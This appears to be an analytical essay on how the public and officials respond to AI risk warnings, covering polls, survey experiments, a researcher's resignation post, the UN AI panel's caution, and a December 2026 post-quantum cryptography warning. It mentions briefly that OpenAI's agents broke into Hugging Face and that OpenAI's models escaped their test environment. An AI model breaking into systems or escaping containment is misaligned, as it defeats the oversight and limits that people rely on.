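People had many other reasons to change their minds about AI. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 percent between April and November 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that roughly one in four adults used chatbots daily, yet more people expected AI to harm society than help it. During the same period, AI companies built unpopular data centres, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

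Other influences on public worry about AI could hide a cry-wolf effect. If failed warnings reduced the share of worried people by 6 percentage points, and fears about jobs and electricity bills raised it by 6, the share would not change. Worry could also fall without a cry-wolf effect, because people who find AI useful may worry less even if they have never noticed a failed prediction.

Researchers also can't assume that people know the record of AI warnings, and people who have never heard of Hinton's prediction about radiologists can't hold it against him. In Quinnipiac University's (2026) polls, 47 percent of adults in April 2025 and 45 percent in March 2026 said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI.

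### Support for rules and for a pause

About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is easy to support because the question included no trade-off. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between two policies that each had one. Eighty percent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and 9 percent wanted to develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

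Support for a pause depends on how the question is worded. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 51 percent supported a pause on some AI research and 25 percent opposed it. In the autumn of 2025, 64 percent of 2,000 adults told the Future of Life Institute that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe. The higher figure doesn't show that support for a pause grew, because the second survey asked about a technology that did not yet exist, and the institute had organised the pause letter and wanted that answer.

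Americans have also kept leaning towards regulation. In a 2024 Pew survey cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 58 percent chose "not far enough" when asked about government regulation of AI, and 21 percent chose "too far". The public at least did not turn against regulation when the dangers described in 2023 did not quickly appear.

### Whom people trust on AI

People who want the government to control AI mostly doubt that it can. In the Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, little changed since 2023. In September, 31 percent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party.

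The public has no more confidence in companies. In Pew's 2024 survey, 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. University researchers had a small advantage over technology companies in 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Fifty percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, compared with 44 percent for technology companies. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the gap may be different today.

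In 2025 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center compared how Americans viewed AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They asked whether each group was credible, prudent, unbiased, willing to correct its mistakes and beneficial to the public. People viewed AI scientists more negatively than the other two groups, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. Views of AI scientists were less divided by politics than views of climate scientists.

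This kind of distrust need not weaken a warning. Someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless has little reason to doubt them when they say they have built something dangerous, but good reason to doubt their promise to manage it. Someone who sees the warnings as advertising, however, has reason to discount them.

Asking people whether they trust companies to *develop* AI doesn't distinguish between these views. A pollster could tell them apart by asking whether executives who warn about AI believe what they say, and whether they exaggerate the danger or play it down.

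### What AI warnings do in experiments

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with three preregistered survey experiments on a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits.

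Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate ones. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic ones, whatever they read. So warnings can still change what people think about AI, and raising concern about one danger doesn't seem to reduce concern about another.

The experiments measured concern right after people read a few headlines, and concern is only an early step towards heeding a warning. Participants also did not read about a failed or revised forecast before the new warning. The results therefore don't show whether people who remember *AI 2027* or GPT-2 as a false alarm would respond less to later warnings.

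### Why one resignation got 100 million views

Attention to warnings from AI researchers who resigned has not fallen steadily, as it should have if the audience were losing patience. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the responses to several of these warnings. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products, his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", posted when he left Anthropic in February 2026, got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post in September passed 100 million within days.

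Views are a poor measure of belief, though the post's view count is hard to reconcile with a public that has stopped listening. One person can view a post several times, so Lichtenberg is wrong to treat the number as over 100 million accounts. The website's software also affects who sees the post, and some viewers surely read it to laugh at it.

Coxon also had advantages that Sharma had lacked seven months earlier. He had the public backing of three former colleagues, Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who called his account "broadly accurate". In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, after OpenAI's models escaped their test environment. People who heard Coxon's warning could connect it with that escape.

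Lichtenberg emphasises data centres instead. Polls showed that a majority of Americans had come to oppose them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 77 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Someone who already resents the industry may be quicker to share an alarming story about it. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible because people keep hearing it.

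Politicians also responded within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. These were statements and proposals, though, and Trump opposed a slowdown.

### The UN scientists' objection

On 21 September three members of the UN's scientific panel on AI spoke at an event in New York. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, a reporter asked about recent warnings, especially Coxon's. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist Maria Ressa complained that people had long talked about AI as if it would either kill everyone or pose hardly any risk. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair,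 wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, because experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

The September caution against "apocalyptic" language was not a claim that AI is safe. In July the same panel had warned that nobody could guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). Bengio himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. But a reader who saw both the July warning and the September caution could easily think the panel had changed its mind.

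The objection also predated the September warnings. Arab News' *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) reports that in February the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for "less hype, less fear" when discussing the new 40-member panel. Barral works for a company that competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, so she also had a commercial interest in the question. The three people who answered a reporter don't speak for all 40 members.

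Bengio's request is close to what the experiments on uncertainty support. Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade combined an observation (his colleagues were frightened) with a forecast (they might be right). Outsiders could check the observation by asking the colleagues, some of whom confirmed it, but nobody could check the forecast.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

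On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the US government's most sensitive networks, which it helps protect, to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods of protecting data are designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries that affected the security of some systems in use. The agencies added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

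Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) backed the finding the next day, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

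"No immediate threat" and "immediately accelerate" can both be right, as a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch to safer methods, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old ones. There is already a problem if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*. If a ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years and the switch takes four, an attack 12 years away is too soon, because a spy can record messages today and read them later.

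The week's news was still confusing. On 30 November Anthropic had announced that its models had found a theoretical attack on the *new* post-quantum standards, and independent cryptographers replied that it was not practical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). On 2 December *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the NCSC had told organisations to keep to their existing schedules. A day later the agency confirmed a threat to methods already in use. The two findings concerned different algorithms, but someone who read only the headlines might wrongly think that the NCSC had reversed itself within a day, or that officials wanted everyone to adopt standards that AI had just broken.

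Investors acted before the matter was clear. Caputo and colleagues report that Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply that week. The joint statement on 5 December was partly meant to calm people. A US official told them, "The world is not ending."

### Why officials acted faster in December

The December warning was narrower than Coxon's and specified a remedy. It concerned existing weaknesses in mathematics that two competing companies had found independently. Government specialists could check the details in secret, which no specialist could do for a prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030.

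Specific warnings were not always well received, however. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November was specific, and outside cryptographers concluded from the details that people need not worry. Governments acted on the other warning, although its public version was vaguer. Most people had to take that warning on trust from the agencies and companies, and even the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Martin doesn't report whether British specialists reproduced the discovery.

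The cost of the remedy may have influenced officials more than the evidence did. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA already had a 1 January deadline in its transition to post-quantum cryptography, so officials had to pay only for speeding up a change they had already chosen. For example, switching a network might cost $100 million whenever it happens, plus $10 million if it is done sooner. If an attack would cost $1 billion, the cost-loss rule justifies hurrying when it would prevent more than a 1 percent chance of that loss. A government with no plan to switch would have to count the full $110 million, so the switch would have to prevent more than an 11 percent chance of the loss.

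A slowdown in AI has no such plan behind it, and Trump thinks it would help China. He could believe both warnings equally and still act only on the one about cryptography. The industry was also united behind the faster switch in December. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists eight companies that supported it, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

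Governments accepted the same finding but responded differently. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 target for the most important systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the dates "aren't optional". He said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic, which may be one reason the agency saw less need to hurry.

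Whitehouse was also answering people who had grown sceptical of an older warning. For years experts had said that quantum computers would break ordinary encryption, and some organisations had put off switching encryption because such machines might never arrive. The new weaknesses gave them another reason to follow the same advice, even if they doubted the original forecast.
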